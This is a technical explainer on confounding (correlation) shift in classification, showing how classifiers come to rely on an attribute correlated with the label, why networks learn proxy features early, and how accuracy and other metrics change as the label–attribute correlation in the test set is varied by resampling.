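# Shifts in the correlation between a label and a confounding attribute: how they degrade classifiers and how to simulate them by resampling

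## What changes and what stays fixed

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to predict a label, y, from an input, x. Its training data often contain another attribute, z, that is not the target of prediction but is related to both x and y, such as the gender of an author or the hospital that produced a medical note. If the relationship between y and z changes after training, accuracy can fall sharply. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts from a person's tweets whether that person smokes. In the training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, so words typical of women get high positive weights. Those weights help as long as new users resemble those in the training data. If only 10% of the women among the new users smoke, while the rate for men is still 50%, the same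 weights wrongly raise the predicted probability that a woman smokes.

Two things have changed in this example, not one. If half the users are women both times, the overall share of smokers drops from 70% to 30%, and a classifier that ignored gender completely would still predict too many smokers. Choosing a different proportion of women does not help, because the overall share is a weighted average:

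p(y=1) = p(y=1|z=1) p(z=1) + p(y=1|z=0) p(z=0)

With the weights fixed and the men's rate fixed, the left side has to move when the women's rate does. To keep it still, the men's rate must move the other way. So let the women go from 90% to 10%, as before, and the men from 10% to 90%. For 1,000 users in each set, half of them women:

| | Smokers (y=1) | Non-smokers (y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
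| Training: women (z=1) | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Training: men (z=0) | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| **Training: all** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Test: women (z=1) | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Test: men (z=0) | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **Test: all** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each cell is a combination of y and z. The row and column totals give the marginals, p(y) and p(z), which stay at one half. Dividing a cell by its row total gives the conditional probability p(y|z), which has reversed.

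Landeiro and Culotta describe such a table by its bias parameter, b = p(y=1|z=1), here the share of smokers among women. It is 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test set. Once the marginals have their values, b determines all four cells. It also determines the Pearson correlation r between y and z:

r = (b − p(y=1)) × √[ p(z=1) / ( p(z=0) p(y=1) p(y=0) ) ]

When both marginals are one half, the correlation simplifies to r = 2b − 1, so r is 0.8 in training and −0.8 in the test set. The correlation gap δ, training r minus test r, is 1.6.

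Landeiro and Culotta define confounding shift as a change in p(y|z) between training and test data, where z is a variable that influences both x and y. This definition doesn't require the marginals p(y) and p(z) to stay fixed, so it covers the original smoking example. In their controlled experiments, however, they choose training and test examples that keep both marginals the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the reason for fixing p(y): a change in it affects a classifier's error even when y and z are unrelated. From here on, "confounding shift" means a change in p(y|z) with both marginals fixed, except where a study changes one of them.

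A reversal is the extreme case. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives a milder example, in which y is a disease and z is an age group. At first, 40% of older people and 20% of younger people have the disease. Later, the figures are 50% and 10%. If the two age groups are equally large, 30% of the population is ill both times, but the correlation between age group and disease rises from about 0.22 to 0.44.

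### What else moves when p(y|z) moves

A classifier for tweets sees x and not z, so what matters to it is how the change in p(y|z) reaches the words. Take the 1,000 users in the table and suppose that 60% of the women and 20% of the men use the word "husband", whether or not they smoke. Suppose also that 50% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers use the word "lighter", whatever their gender, and that within a cell the two words occur independently. These invented figures describe p(x|y,z), the distribution of inputs inside each cell, and they are the same in training and test. The rest is arithmetic:

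| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Women among smokers | 90% | 10% |
| Smokers who use "husband" | 56% | 24% |
| Smokers among users of "husband" | 70% | 30% |
| Smokers among women who use "lighter" | 98% | 36% |
| All users who use "husband" | 40% | 40% |
| All users who use "lighter" | 30% | 30% |
| All users who use both words | 15.2% | 8.8% |

The first row is p(z|y), which equals p(y|z)p(z)/p(y), so it must change if p(y|z) changes and the marginals stay fixed. The second is p(x|y), the average of p(x|y,z) over z, weighted by p(z|y). *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that when p(y) and p(x|y,z) are fixed, any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels is due entirely to the change in p(z|y). If x were independent of z given y, p(x|y) would not change and the shift would do no harm.

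In the third row, p(y|x) has also changed, and the same word is evidence for smoking in one set and against it in the other. The fourth row shows that giving the classifier the person's gender would not restore the old probabilities. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove the general rule that the new p(y|x,z) equals the old one multiplied, for each label, by the new p(y|z) over the old p(y|z), then rescaled so that the results sum to one. For a woman who uses "lighter", the odds of smoking fall by a factor of 81, from 45:1 to 5:9.

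The last three rows concern p(x). Both words are as common as before, but the combination is much rarer because there are fewer women who smoke. So p(x) usually changes too, but in how features occur together, which someone tracking only single-word frequencies would miss.

However, p(y|x) stays fixed if the input fully determines the label, because it is then zero or one whatever the mix of cells. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the corresponding point about label shift, a related change discussed below. A trained classifier can still degrade, since it may have learned to use something other than the part of the input that determines the label.

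Resampling keeps p(x|y,z) fixed by construction. The selection of users for each set depends only on their label and confounder value, so the female smokers in training and in test are random draws from one pool and differ only by chance. When the shift occurs naturally, a fixed p(x|y,z) is an assumption. In the disease example, it means that patients of a given age with the disease have the same symptoms as before, however common the disease has become at that age. This is plausible for many illnesses but less obviously so for tweets, because people's vocabulary also changes over the years.

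### Other kinds of shift

Two better-known shifts, covariate shift and label shift, have similar-sounding definitions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves p(y|x) unchanged, and label shift as a change in p(y) that leaves p(x|y) unchanged. Its example of label shift is a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, followed some months later by an outbreak. Pneumonia still causes the same symptoms, so p(x|y) is unchanged, but a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia, so p(y|x) has risen. Covariate shift fits the opposite causal direction, in which x causes y. According to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), a change in the distribution of x is then no reason to expect a change in p(y|x).

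| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y\|x) |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x\|y) |
| Change in z alone | p(z) | p(y\|z) and p(x\|y,z), hence p(y\|x,z) |
| Confounding shift | p(y\|z) | p(y), p(z) and p(x\|y,z) |

Some papers on confounding define these terms more loosely. Landeiro and Culotta describe covariate shift simply as a change in p(x), which would include most confounding shifts too. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for simulating confounding shifts, has a table that lists p(y|x) as the quantity label shift preserves, but the pneumonia example shows that label shift does not preserve it.

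The smoking table shows neither covariate shift nor label shift. What "husband" implies about smoking changes, which rules out covariate shift, and the frequency of "husband" among smokers changes, which rules out label shift. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) points out that the change is a label shift if the pair (y, z) is treated as one label with four values, because the frequencies of those values change while the distribution of inputs within each stays the same. Methods that look for label shift in y alone look for a change in p(y), so they miss a shift that leaves p(y) unchanged, as Teisseyre and Mielniczuk note.

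A change in z alone is the easiest to confuse with confounding shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separate the two with the weighted average given earlier, p(y) = Σ p(y|z)p(z), where one factor can change without the other. Suppose women make up 80% of the new users instead of 50%, while 90% of women and 10% of men still smoke, as in training. This is not a problem for a classifier that receives z as an input, because p(y|x,z) does not change, and Teisseyre and Mielniczuk regard the case as unproblematic for that reason. But it does affect a classifier that sees only tweets, because the share of smokers among users of "husband" rises from 70% to 84% as more of those users are women.

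*Feature salience* (2026) illustrates both changes with a photographer who mostly takes pictures of dogs. A classifier learns to associate that photographer's images with dogs, so it generalizes poorly if the photographer's work is missing from the test set (a change in p(z)) or if the photographer starts taking as many pictures of cats as of dogs (a change in p(y|z)).

### Where the link between y and z comes from

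Landeiro and Culotta draw a graph with one arrow from z to x and another from z to y. Gender (z) influences both the words people use (x) and how likely they are to smoke (y). In causal inference, such a variable is called a confounder. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a study of whether chronic kidney disease raises mortality. Age makes both kidney disease and death more likely, so part of the apparent effect of kidney disease is due to age. Landeiro and Culotta call their graph for text classification "non-causal" because they aim to predict smoking, not explain it.

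Besides those two arrows, the graph needs a link between x and y. Without one, x and y would be independent once z is known, and tweets would carry no information about smoking beyond what they reveal about gender. Tan and colleagues consider both directions, with the label influencing the text or the text influencing the label.

In a common variant, y and z both point to x, with no arrow between y and z. A hidden common cause, u, points to both y and z. Sun and colleagues suggest hospital location as an example of u. Location affects which diseases are common and who the patients are, and the disease and the patient together produce the X-ray. When the mix of locations changes, p(y,z) changes but p(x|y,z) does not. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, start from the same structure and note that intervening to change z would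 not change y. Such a correlation might not last, because it can change when the data come from different places, even if every mechanism stays the same. In the first graph, p(y|z) changes only if the relationship between gender and smoking changes.

The correlation can also come from selection rather than a hidden cause. Veitch and colleagues give the example of film reviews. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre and rating are then correlated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among films in general, and the correlation disappears when the classifier is used on all films. Resampling is deliberate selection of this kind. Because the experimenter selects only on y and z, p(x|y,z) stays the same whichever causal graph produced the original data.

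### "Spurious" and other names

Much of the literature calls the link between y and z a spurious correlation, which in statistics means a correlation that is not causal. Such a correlation can still be useful for prediction, as Bell and Wang (2024) show in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict the tides reasonably well from the brightness because the relation is stable. Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed to generalize to new data, a human would not use it, or it was harmful.

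Under confounding shift, the main objection to using a confounded feature is that the model may not generalize. Sun and colleagues say that features are "spurious" because their correlation with the label is expected to change. Until it does, they are useful for prediction. A doctor interpreting a positive test considers how common the disease is among similar patients, and a model that infers a patient's background from an X-ray can likewise predict better when the image is ambiguous. *Feature salience* goes further, arguing that learning from a confounded association is not a problem in itself, since the association may reflect biological mechanisms that hold in every population. Veitch and colleagues leave the decision to the analyst, since using genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be reasonable in one application and not in another. A training set from a single place and time cannot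 show whether the correlation will hold elsewhere, because it contains only one value of p(y|z).

This shift has several names. Tan and colleagues call it provenance shift when z is the source of the data, as with clinical notes from two hospitals, and count it as a form of confounding shift. Wiles and colleagues call it a shift by spurious correlation; in their version the attributes are always independent in the test set, so the correlation disappears but never reverses. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk call it conditional probability shift and allow p(z) to change as well. Yi and colleagues call it correlation shift, and fix p(y) but not p(z). Correlation shift is usually paired with diversity shift. *OoD-Bench* (2021) measures both in datasets and finds that most contain mainly one or the other. Both terms are still in use. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues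 use "diversity shift" for test inputs from a region that the training data did not cover, and "correlation shift" for a spurious correlation that changes or reverses.

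## How a classifier comes to rely on the attribute

In the training half of the smoking table, 90% of the women and 10% of the men smoke, so a classifier that infers gender from tweets makes fewer errors there than one that does not. Using gender is reasonable given this training data, but much of the harm from confounding shift starts with it. The way neural networks learn can then increase their reliance on gender, even when the input contains enough information to predict smoking without it.

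### The best rule for the training distribution

Suppose that the input has two parts. Core features, x_c, carry information about the label itself, as the word "lighter" does about smoking. Proxy features reveal the attribute, as "husband" does. Suppose also that the core features depend only on y and that the proxy features reveal z completely, so that knowing x amounts to knowing x_c and z. Bayes' rule then gives

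p(y|x) ∝ p(x_c|y) p(y|z)

Dividing this expression for y=1 by the same expression for y=0, and taking natural logarithms, gives the log-odds of the label:

log [ p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) ] = log [ p(x_c|y=1) / p(x_c|y=0) ] + log [ p(y=1|z) / p(y=0|z) ]

Confounding shift changes the attribute term, which depends only on p(y|z), but not the core term, which contains x_c. When both marginals are one half, p(y=1|z=1) is b and p(y=1|z=0) is 1 − b, so the attribute term is log(b/(1−b)) for z=1 and −log(b/(1−b)) for z=0.

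At b = 0.9 the term is ±2.20, so being a woman multiplies the odds of smoking by nine. At b = 0.5 the term is zero. If b drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the correct term for a woman becomes −2.20, and a classifier that still adds 2.20 overstates her log-odds by 4.39. This is a factor of 81 in the odds, the same factor by which the odds fell for the woman who uses "lighter".

The clean split into two terms holds only if z does not affect the core features. If women who smoke mention lighters less often than men who smoke, the core term depends on gender too. Sun and colleagues call the association "purely spurious" when such a split exists. They suspect such splits are common, at least in the standard benchmarks, because simply equalizing the cells works well there.

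### A worked example

Let x_c be a score for how much a person's tweets sound like a smoker's. Whatever the person's gender, x_c is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 for smokers and −1 for non-smokers. The tweets also reveal gender, and b_train is 0.9.

For these two distributions, the core term is 2x_c. The optimal rule therefore predicts that a woman smokes if 2x_c + 2.20 is positive, that is, if x_c > −1.10. For a man, the threshold is +1.10. A rule that uses only the core feature has a threshold of zero for both sexes.

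Under the training correlation, z predicts the right label in the aligned cells (women who smoke and men who don't) and the wrong label in the conflicting cells (women who don't smoke and men who do). Women who smoke have an average score of +1, which is 2.10 standard deviations above the women's threshold of −1.10, so the optimal rule classifies 98.2% of them correctly. Women who don't smoke have an average score of −1, which is also slightly above the threshold, so the rule classifies only 46.1% of them correctly. The figures for men are the same by symmetry.

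| Rule | Aligned cells | Conflicting cells | b_test = b_train | b_test = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Optimal for b_train = 0.7 | 92.3% | 71.8% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Optimal for b_train = 0.9 | 98.2% | 46.1% | 93.0% | 51.3% |
| Gender only, b_train = 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

Among 1,000 training users, the rule for b_train = 0.9 classifies 127 more aligned cases correctly than the core-only rule, and 38 fewer conflicting ones. In the reversed test set, it classifies 14 more aligned cases correctly and 342 fewer conflicting ones. Its accuracy is therefore 8.9 percentage points higher than the core-only rule's in training but 32.8 points lower in the test set. With b_train = 0.7, the gain is only 2.0 points and the loss is 10.3. Comparing the rules on held-out data from the training source would not reveal this problem, because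 the rule that uses gender would score higher there too.

The optimal rule gets most conflicting cases wrong when b is above 0.88, because the attribute term then exceeds 2, the average size of the core term. This threshold depends on how informative the core feature is. If the score had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the core term would shrink to x_c/2 while the attribute term stayed at 2.20, and accuracy in the conflicting cells would drop from 46.1% to 4.5%.

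### When the input reveals only part of z

Tweets seldom state a person's gender, so a classifier has to infer it. Let q be the probability that z=1 given the proxy features. With balanced marginals, the attribute term becomes

log [ ( qb + (1−q)(1−b) ) / ( q(1−b) + (1−q)b ) ]

In the earlier example, 60% of women and 20% of men use "husband", so q is 0.75 for a user of that word. At b = 0.9, the attribute term is log(7/3), or 0.85, the same value it would have if the classifier knew the user's gender and b were 0.7. One word is weak evidence, but a person's tweets contain many words. Five independent words, each as informative as "husband", would raise q to 0.996.

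The term is zero only if b or q is one half. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) proves an equivalent result for a model that learns two tasks. The best classifier for one task uses the other task's features unless the two labels agree exactly half the time. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) considers Gaussian proxy features. The optimal classifier in that setting weights each feature, core or proxy, by its mean divided by its variance, so a low-variance proxy can outweigh a high-variance core feature.

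If the input contains no information about z, q is always one half and the attribute term vanishes for any value of b. The correlation between label and attribute can then reverse without affecting the classifier. In practice, most inputs contain some information about z, but the harm from a reversal is small when that information is weak.

Landeiro and Culotta reach the same conclusion through omitted-variable bias, a standard idea in the social sciences. Suppose that the label depends linearly on one feature x and on the attribute:

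y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε

and that z is itself related to x:

z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ

where ε and τ are errors. A model without z has to explain y by x alone. Substituting the second equation into the first shows what coefficient x will get:

y = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)x + (ε + β₂τ)

The coefficient of x has changed by β₂δ₁, the product of the attribute's link to the label (β₂) and its link to the input (δ₁), so there is no bias if either is zero.

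The word "husband" illustrates the formula. Among people of the same gender, it carries no information about smoking, so β₁ = 0. Women's smoking rate in the training data exceeds men's by 0.8, so β₂ = 0.8. Women make up 75% of the people who use the word and 33.3% of those who don't, so δ₁ = 0.417. The product β₂δ₁ is 0.333, which matches the difference in smoking rates between people who use "husband" (70%) and those who don't (36.7%). This is the right coefficient for predicting smoking in the training population from this word alone, though a social scientist who wants to know whether x affects y would call it an error. In the reversed test set, β₂ is −0.8 and δ₁ is unchanged, so the coefficient should be −0.333.

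### Why networks learn proxy features first

So far, a noisy core feature has made reliance on z unavoidable. In many image datasets, though, the core feature has very little noise. A photograph of a duck shows a duck whatever the background, so the best rule for the training data could ignore the background. Networks often use the background anyway, which must be due to how they learn.

An early explanation was that features compete. In logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a few highly predictive features can keep the weights of weaker ones smaller than they should be. Landeiro and Culotta recall a 1990s self-driving system trained on roads with a prominent ditch alongside. The model relied mainly on the ditch and drove poorly on roads without one.

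Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss most. With the usual logistic loss, each example affects the update in proportion to the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong label. The network quickly comes to rely on a feature if it is easy to compute and most examples push its weight in the same direction.

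*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies this with artificial inputs made of +1s and −1s. The core feature is the product of one set of entries and determines the label completely. The proxy feature is the product of a smaller set and agrees with the label in a share b of the examples. The more entries a product has, the harder it is to learn. At the start of training, the pull towards the proxy exceeds the pull towards the core feature by a factor equal to 2b − 1 times a term that grows exponentially with the difference in the number of entries. With balanced marginals, 2b − 1 is the correlation r.

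The same factor appears in a condition from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They prove, for an idealized network whose behavior is close to linear in its weights, that the proxy feature grows faster at first if

(strength of proxy feature) × (2b − 1) > strength of core feature

The proxy feature has to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature at b = 0.9, and ten times as strong at b = 0.55. During this early period, the expected loss is below log 2, the loss from giving both classes equal probability, for every aligned example and above it for every conflicting one, no matter how clear the core feature is in that example.

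They also trained an image network on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background, water or land, usually matches the bird. During training, they periodically showed the network the birds and the backgrounds separately. Its response to the backgrounds reached its final level much sooner than its response to the birds.

Learning the proxy feature early matters because it slows the learning of the core feature, as Qiu and colleagues show. They first prove that the best classifier that uses only the proxy feature has log-odds of ±log(b/(1−b)), which is the attribute term again. Suppose a network matches this classifier on 1,000 training examples with b = 0.9. It gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1 in each of the 900 aligned examples and 0.9 in each of the 100 conflicting ones. These probabilities determine how strongly each example pulls on the features,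 so the aligned and conflicting examples each pull with a total strength of 90. The two pulls cancel on the proxy feature, which stops growing, and add up to 180 on the core feature. A network that had learned nothing yet would give every wrong label a probability of 0.5, and the total pull on its core feature would be 500.

The network therefore learns the core feature at 4b(1−b) times the normal speed, which is 84% at b = 0.7, 36% at b = 0.9 and 4% at b = 0.99. In the experiments, learning time changed little with the correlation up to a threshold, then rose steeply. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at b = 0.99, but with limited data the delay lowered its final performance. Proxy features almost as complex as the core feature also slowed learning considerably.

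Qiu and colleagues had to assume parts of this sequence, for example that the network had already learned the proxy feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove the whole course of training for one case. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh random batch of examples at each step. The label depends on whether two of the d inputs are equal, which no linear rule can compute, and the proxy is a third input.

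Both features grow exponentially from the start, at similar rates, but the proxy feature has a head start that increases with the square root of d. Once the proxy feature is large, the network classifies the aligned examples confidently, so they contribute little to the gradient. The conflicting examples still contribute, but there are so few of them that the core feature almost stops growing. By the time the network would have learned the core feature without the proxy, its accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as d increases.

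That theorem requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar use simulations and a simplified model of a single neuron. In that model, the proxy feature levels off at log(b/(1−b)), while the core feature keeps growing exponentially until it overtakes the proxy. By their formula, the core feature's growth rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are conflicting, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. The theorem is consistent with the networks eventually learning the core feature at b = 0.99, because it concerns an amount of training that would have been enough without the proxy, and those networks trained for much longer.

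In both papers, the networks split into separate groups of neurons for the core feature and the proxy feature. At high b, the proxy group keeps its weights even after the core group has learned the task. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the finite length of training. The best weight for the proxy feature approaches zero only as the network becomes infinitely confident in the core feature, and until then the proxy still reduces the training loss.

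A network does not always learn one kind of feature before the other. When Qiu and colleagues used functions that a network can learn in stages, from simple parts to complex ones, it learned core and proxy features at the same time. This matters for remedies that use a network's errors early in training to identify conflicting examples.

### Memorizing the conflicting examples

A network is overparameterized if it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Such a network can reach zero training error without learning the core feature, by memorizing the examples for which the proxy predicts the wrong label. The classic analysis is *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020).

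Many rules fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to find one with small weights. Memorizing an example requires extra weight, so training favors rules that memorize few examples. A model that relies on a clean proxy feature has to memorize only the examples where the proxy conflicts with the label, while a model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorize that feature's errors across every combination of label and attribute.

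In the Gaussian example, the core-only rule makes about 159 errors on 1,000 training users. Gender alone makes about 100 errors at b_train = 0.9 and 300 at b_train = 0.7, so relying on gender takes less memorization than the core-only rule at 0.9 and more at 0.7. A rule that uses both makes fewer errors than either alone, about 70 at b_train = 0.9, and more than three quarters of those are on conflicting examples.

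Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many irrelevant inputs that it can use to memorize training examples. If the proxy is clean, the core feature is noisy, and at most one training example in 2,001 is conflicting, the model's error rate in its worst cell is at least two thirds. In simulations with 10% conflicting examples, the worst-cell error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for very large ones. When the researchers replaced the proxy feature with noise, large models did best, which confirms that size alone was not the problem.

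In these comparisons, the training procedure gave extra weight to the conflicting examples as a remedy, so the results don't show that larger models suffer more from confounding shift in general. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with gender, the smallest network trained with this weighting had a worst-cell error of 25.6%, and the largest ones exceeded 60%. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-cell errors at every size when they trained without the weighting. The weighting forces a small model to use the core feature because the model can't memorize the conflicting examples. It stops working for a large model, which can fit those examples whatever their weight.

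### Learning rate, batch size and noise

Whether a network stops relying on the proxy feature also depends on the training settings. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and trained most of their networks until they fitted all the training data. Higher rates improved accuracy in the worst cell on CelebA and Waterbirds, and accuracy when the correlation was absent on other image datasets, up to the point where training became unstable.

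Their explanation is that large steps quickly make the network overconfident while it still relies on the proxy feature. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 examples, the pulls on the proxy feature cancelled at log-odds of ±2.20. Suppose that a large step doubles the log-odds to ±4.39. The probability of the wrong label is then about 0.012 in an aligned example and 0.988 in a conflicting one, so the 900 aligned examples pull with a total strength of 11 and the 100 conflicting ones with 99. The conflicting examples now dominate training, and the proxy feature shrinks. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks in which conflicting examples had at some point dominated the loss were the most robust, as this account predicts. In the simplified dynamics of LaBonte and Muthukumar, a proxy feature that overshoots its equilibrium also shrinks again.

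In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about batch size. They treat each training example as a player that supports either the core or the proxy part of the network and is better off if the next step reduces its own loss. Their analysis predicts that gradient descent on the full dataset mainly trains the proxy part, and that the randomness of small batches shifts training towards the core part. In their experiments with colored digits, where color was the proxy for the digit, smaller batches reduced reliance on color.

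This seems to conflict with the proof that SGD suppresses the core feature, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem assumes very large batches, which bring SGD close to full-batch descent, and almost no conflicting examples. Li and colleagues assume that separate core and proxy parts already exist and don't derive how they form. The experimental evidence for both settings is so far more convincing than the theory, and it comes mostly from images.

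Li and colleagues also found that random noise in the images increased the classifier's reliance on color, although the noise carried no information about the label. This may be because noise blurs a digit's shape more than its overall color. In the log-odds formula, that would weaken the core term and leave the attribute term nearly intact, as in the Gaussian example with a standard deviation of 2.

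Better training settings cannot always prevent a classifier from relying on z. In most of these experiments the core feature determines the label, so a network can ignore z without losing accuracy on the training distribution. If the core feature is noisy, as with tweets and smoking, even a perfect training procedure would produce a rule that uses z.

### How unequal the cells can be

A classifier trained on unequal cells can be nearly as accurate as one trained on equal cells, even if z does harm because some cells are larger than others. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, using a Gaussian model much like the one above. They computed the optimal classifier for each of 117,649 mixes of the four cells, then its accuracy on a test set with equal cells. Training on equal cells gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes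 gave at least 91.8%.

The attribute term depends on p(y|z), not directly on the sizes of the cells. Suppose 80% of the users are women, and half the women and half the men smoke. Female smokers and female non-smokers then each make up 40% of the data, while male smokers and male non-smokers each make up 10%. The attribute term is still zero, and the optimal classifier ignores gender.

Another reason is that a weak correlation does little damage. In the smoking example with equal cells in the test set, the core-only rule scores 84.1%. The optimal rule for b_train = 0.6 scores only 0.5 points less. The loss grows to 2.1 points at 0.7, 5.4 at 0.8 and 12.0 at 0.9. The slowdown factor 4b(1−b) also changes little at first, falling from 1 at b = 0.5 to 0.96 at b = 0.6.

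Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned image and text networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets. Many unequal mixes again performed almost as well as equal cells, and some performed better. In the Gaussian model, no mix can beat equal cells on such a test set, so real networks may behave differently from the model, although the best of 343 results will also be partly due to luck.

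## How accuracy moves with the test correlation

After training, a classifier's weights are fixed, and so is its accuracy within each cell. Resampling the test set changes only how many examples come from each cell. Overall accuracy is therefore the average of the four cell accuracies, weighted by cell size.

Let a₁₁ be the accuracy in the cell with y=1 and z=1, a₀₁ the accuracy in the cell with y=0 and z=1, and so on. If the marginals are fixed, b_test (written b in the table) determines the size of every cell:

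| Cell | Share of the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| y=1, z=1 | p(z=1) b | a₁₁ |
| y=0, z=1 | p(z=1) (1 − b) | a₀₁ |
| y=1, z=0 | p(y=1) − p(z=1) b | a₁₀ |
| y=0, z=0 | p(z=0) − p(y=1) + p(z=1) b | a₀₀ |

Multiplying each share by its accuracy and adding the results gives

accuracy = constant + p(z=1) (a₁₁ + a₀₀ − a₀₁ − a₁₀) × b_test

where the constant is p(z=1)a₀₁ + p(y=1)a₁₀ + [p(z=0) − p(y=1)]a₀₀. This is a straight line. In a test set of 1,000 users, half of them women, raising b_test by 0.1 replaces 50 women who don't smoke with 50 who do, and 50 men who smoke with 50 who don't. Each such swap has the same effect on accuracy wherever it starts.

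The slope is zero for a classifier that ignores z, provided z does not affect the core features. It is also zero for a classifier that overpredicts "smoker" equally for both sexes, because the errors cancel in the bracket. When the marginals are fixed, r is a linear function of b, so accuracy is also linear in the test correlation and, for a given training set, in δ.

The factor p(z=1) makes the line flatter when the attribute is rare. In one of their datasets, Landeiro and Culotta predict whether a film review is positive, with z=1 for horror films, about 18% of the films. With the same four cell accuracies, the slope would be just over a third of the slope for an attribute that half the examples share. They too attribute the smaller changes in accuracy on this dataset to the scarcity of horror films.

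### When using the attribute pays

In the Gaussian smoking example, the optimal rule for b_train = 0.9 was right in 98.2% of aligned cases and 46.1% of conflicting ones. Its line is

accuracy = 0.461 + 0.521 × b_test

The core-only rule scores 84.1% at every b_test, and the two lines cross at about 0.73. Using gender therefore improves accuracy only if more than about 73% of the women in the test set smoke. A fall in the correlation from 0.8 to 0.46 is enough to remove the advantage, even though the correlation is still positive.

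The optimal rule for b_train = 0.7 has a flatter line, which crosses the core-only rule's line at b_test = 0.60. This rule is also more accurate than the rule for b_train = 0.9 whenever b_test is below 0.81. At an expected b_test of 0.8, a training set with b_train = 0.7 is therefore slightly better than one with 0.9, although both differ from the expected value by 0.1.

Some of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable. At b_test = 0.5, the rule for b_train = 0.9 scores 72.1%, 20.9 points less than in training. No rule can score more than 84.1% on that test set, because gender no longer predicts smoking. So 8.9 points of the fall come from losing gender as a predictor, and the other 12.0 come from the classifier still relying on it. At b_test = 0.1, gender is as informative as it was in training, and a rule fitted to that test set would score 93.0% again, so the whole fall of 41.7 points is due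 to the classifier.

The line also keeps rising beyond b_train, to 98.2% at b_test = 1. A shift that strengthens the training correlation improves accuracy, so judging a shift's effect requires knowing its direction as well as its size.

### What each metric can show

The table shows how the rule for b_train = 0.9 performs on three test sets. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen smoker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-smoker.

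| Metric | b_test = 0.9 | b_test = 0.5 | b_test = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |
| Worst accuracy over values of z | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |
| Worst accuracy over cells | 46.1% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| AUC, everyone together | 0.979 | 0.821 | 0.536 |
| AUC within each sex | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Average confidence | 93% | 86% | 80% |

"Worst-group accuracy" can refer to the second or the third row. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, calls it the most common metric and defines the groups as cells, as do Sagawa and colleagues. Worst-cell accuracy is one of the four constants, so it does not depend on b_test. It reveals reliance on z even when the test set has the same correlation as the training set, but it does not measure how performance changes with the correlation.

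The survey also lists the average accuracy over the four groups and the accuracy on conflicting examples. With balanced marginals, both are points on the accuracy line, the first at b_test = 0.5 and the second at b_test = 0.

If the groups are instead the values of z, accuracy among women and accuracy among men are each a straight line in b_test. For women, the line is a₀₁ + (a₁₁ − a₀₁) × b_test. Worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two lines at each b_test, so it may have a kink where they cross. In the symmetric smoking example the two lines coincide, so worst-group accuracy equals overall accuracy.

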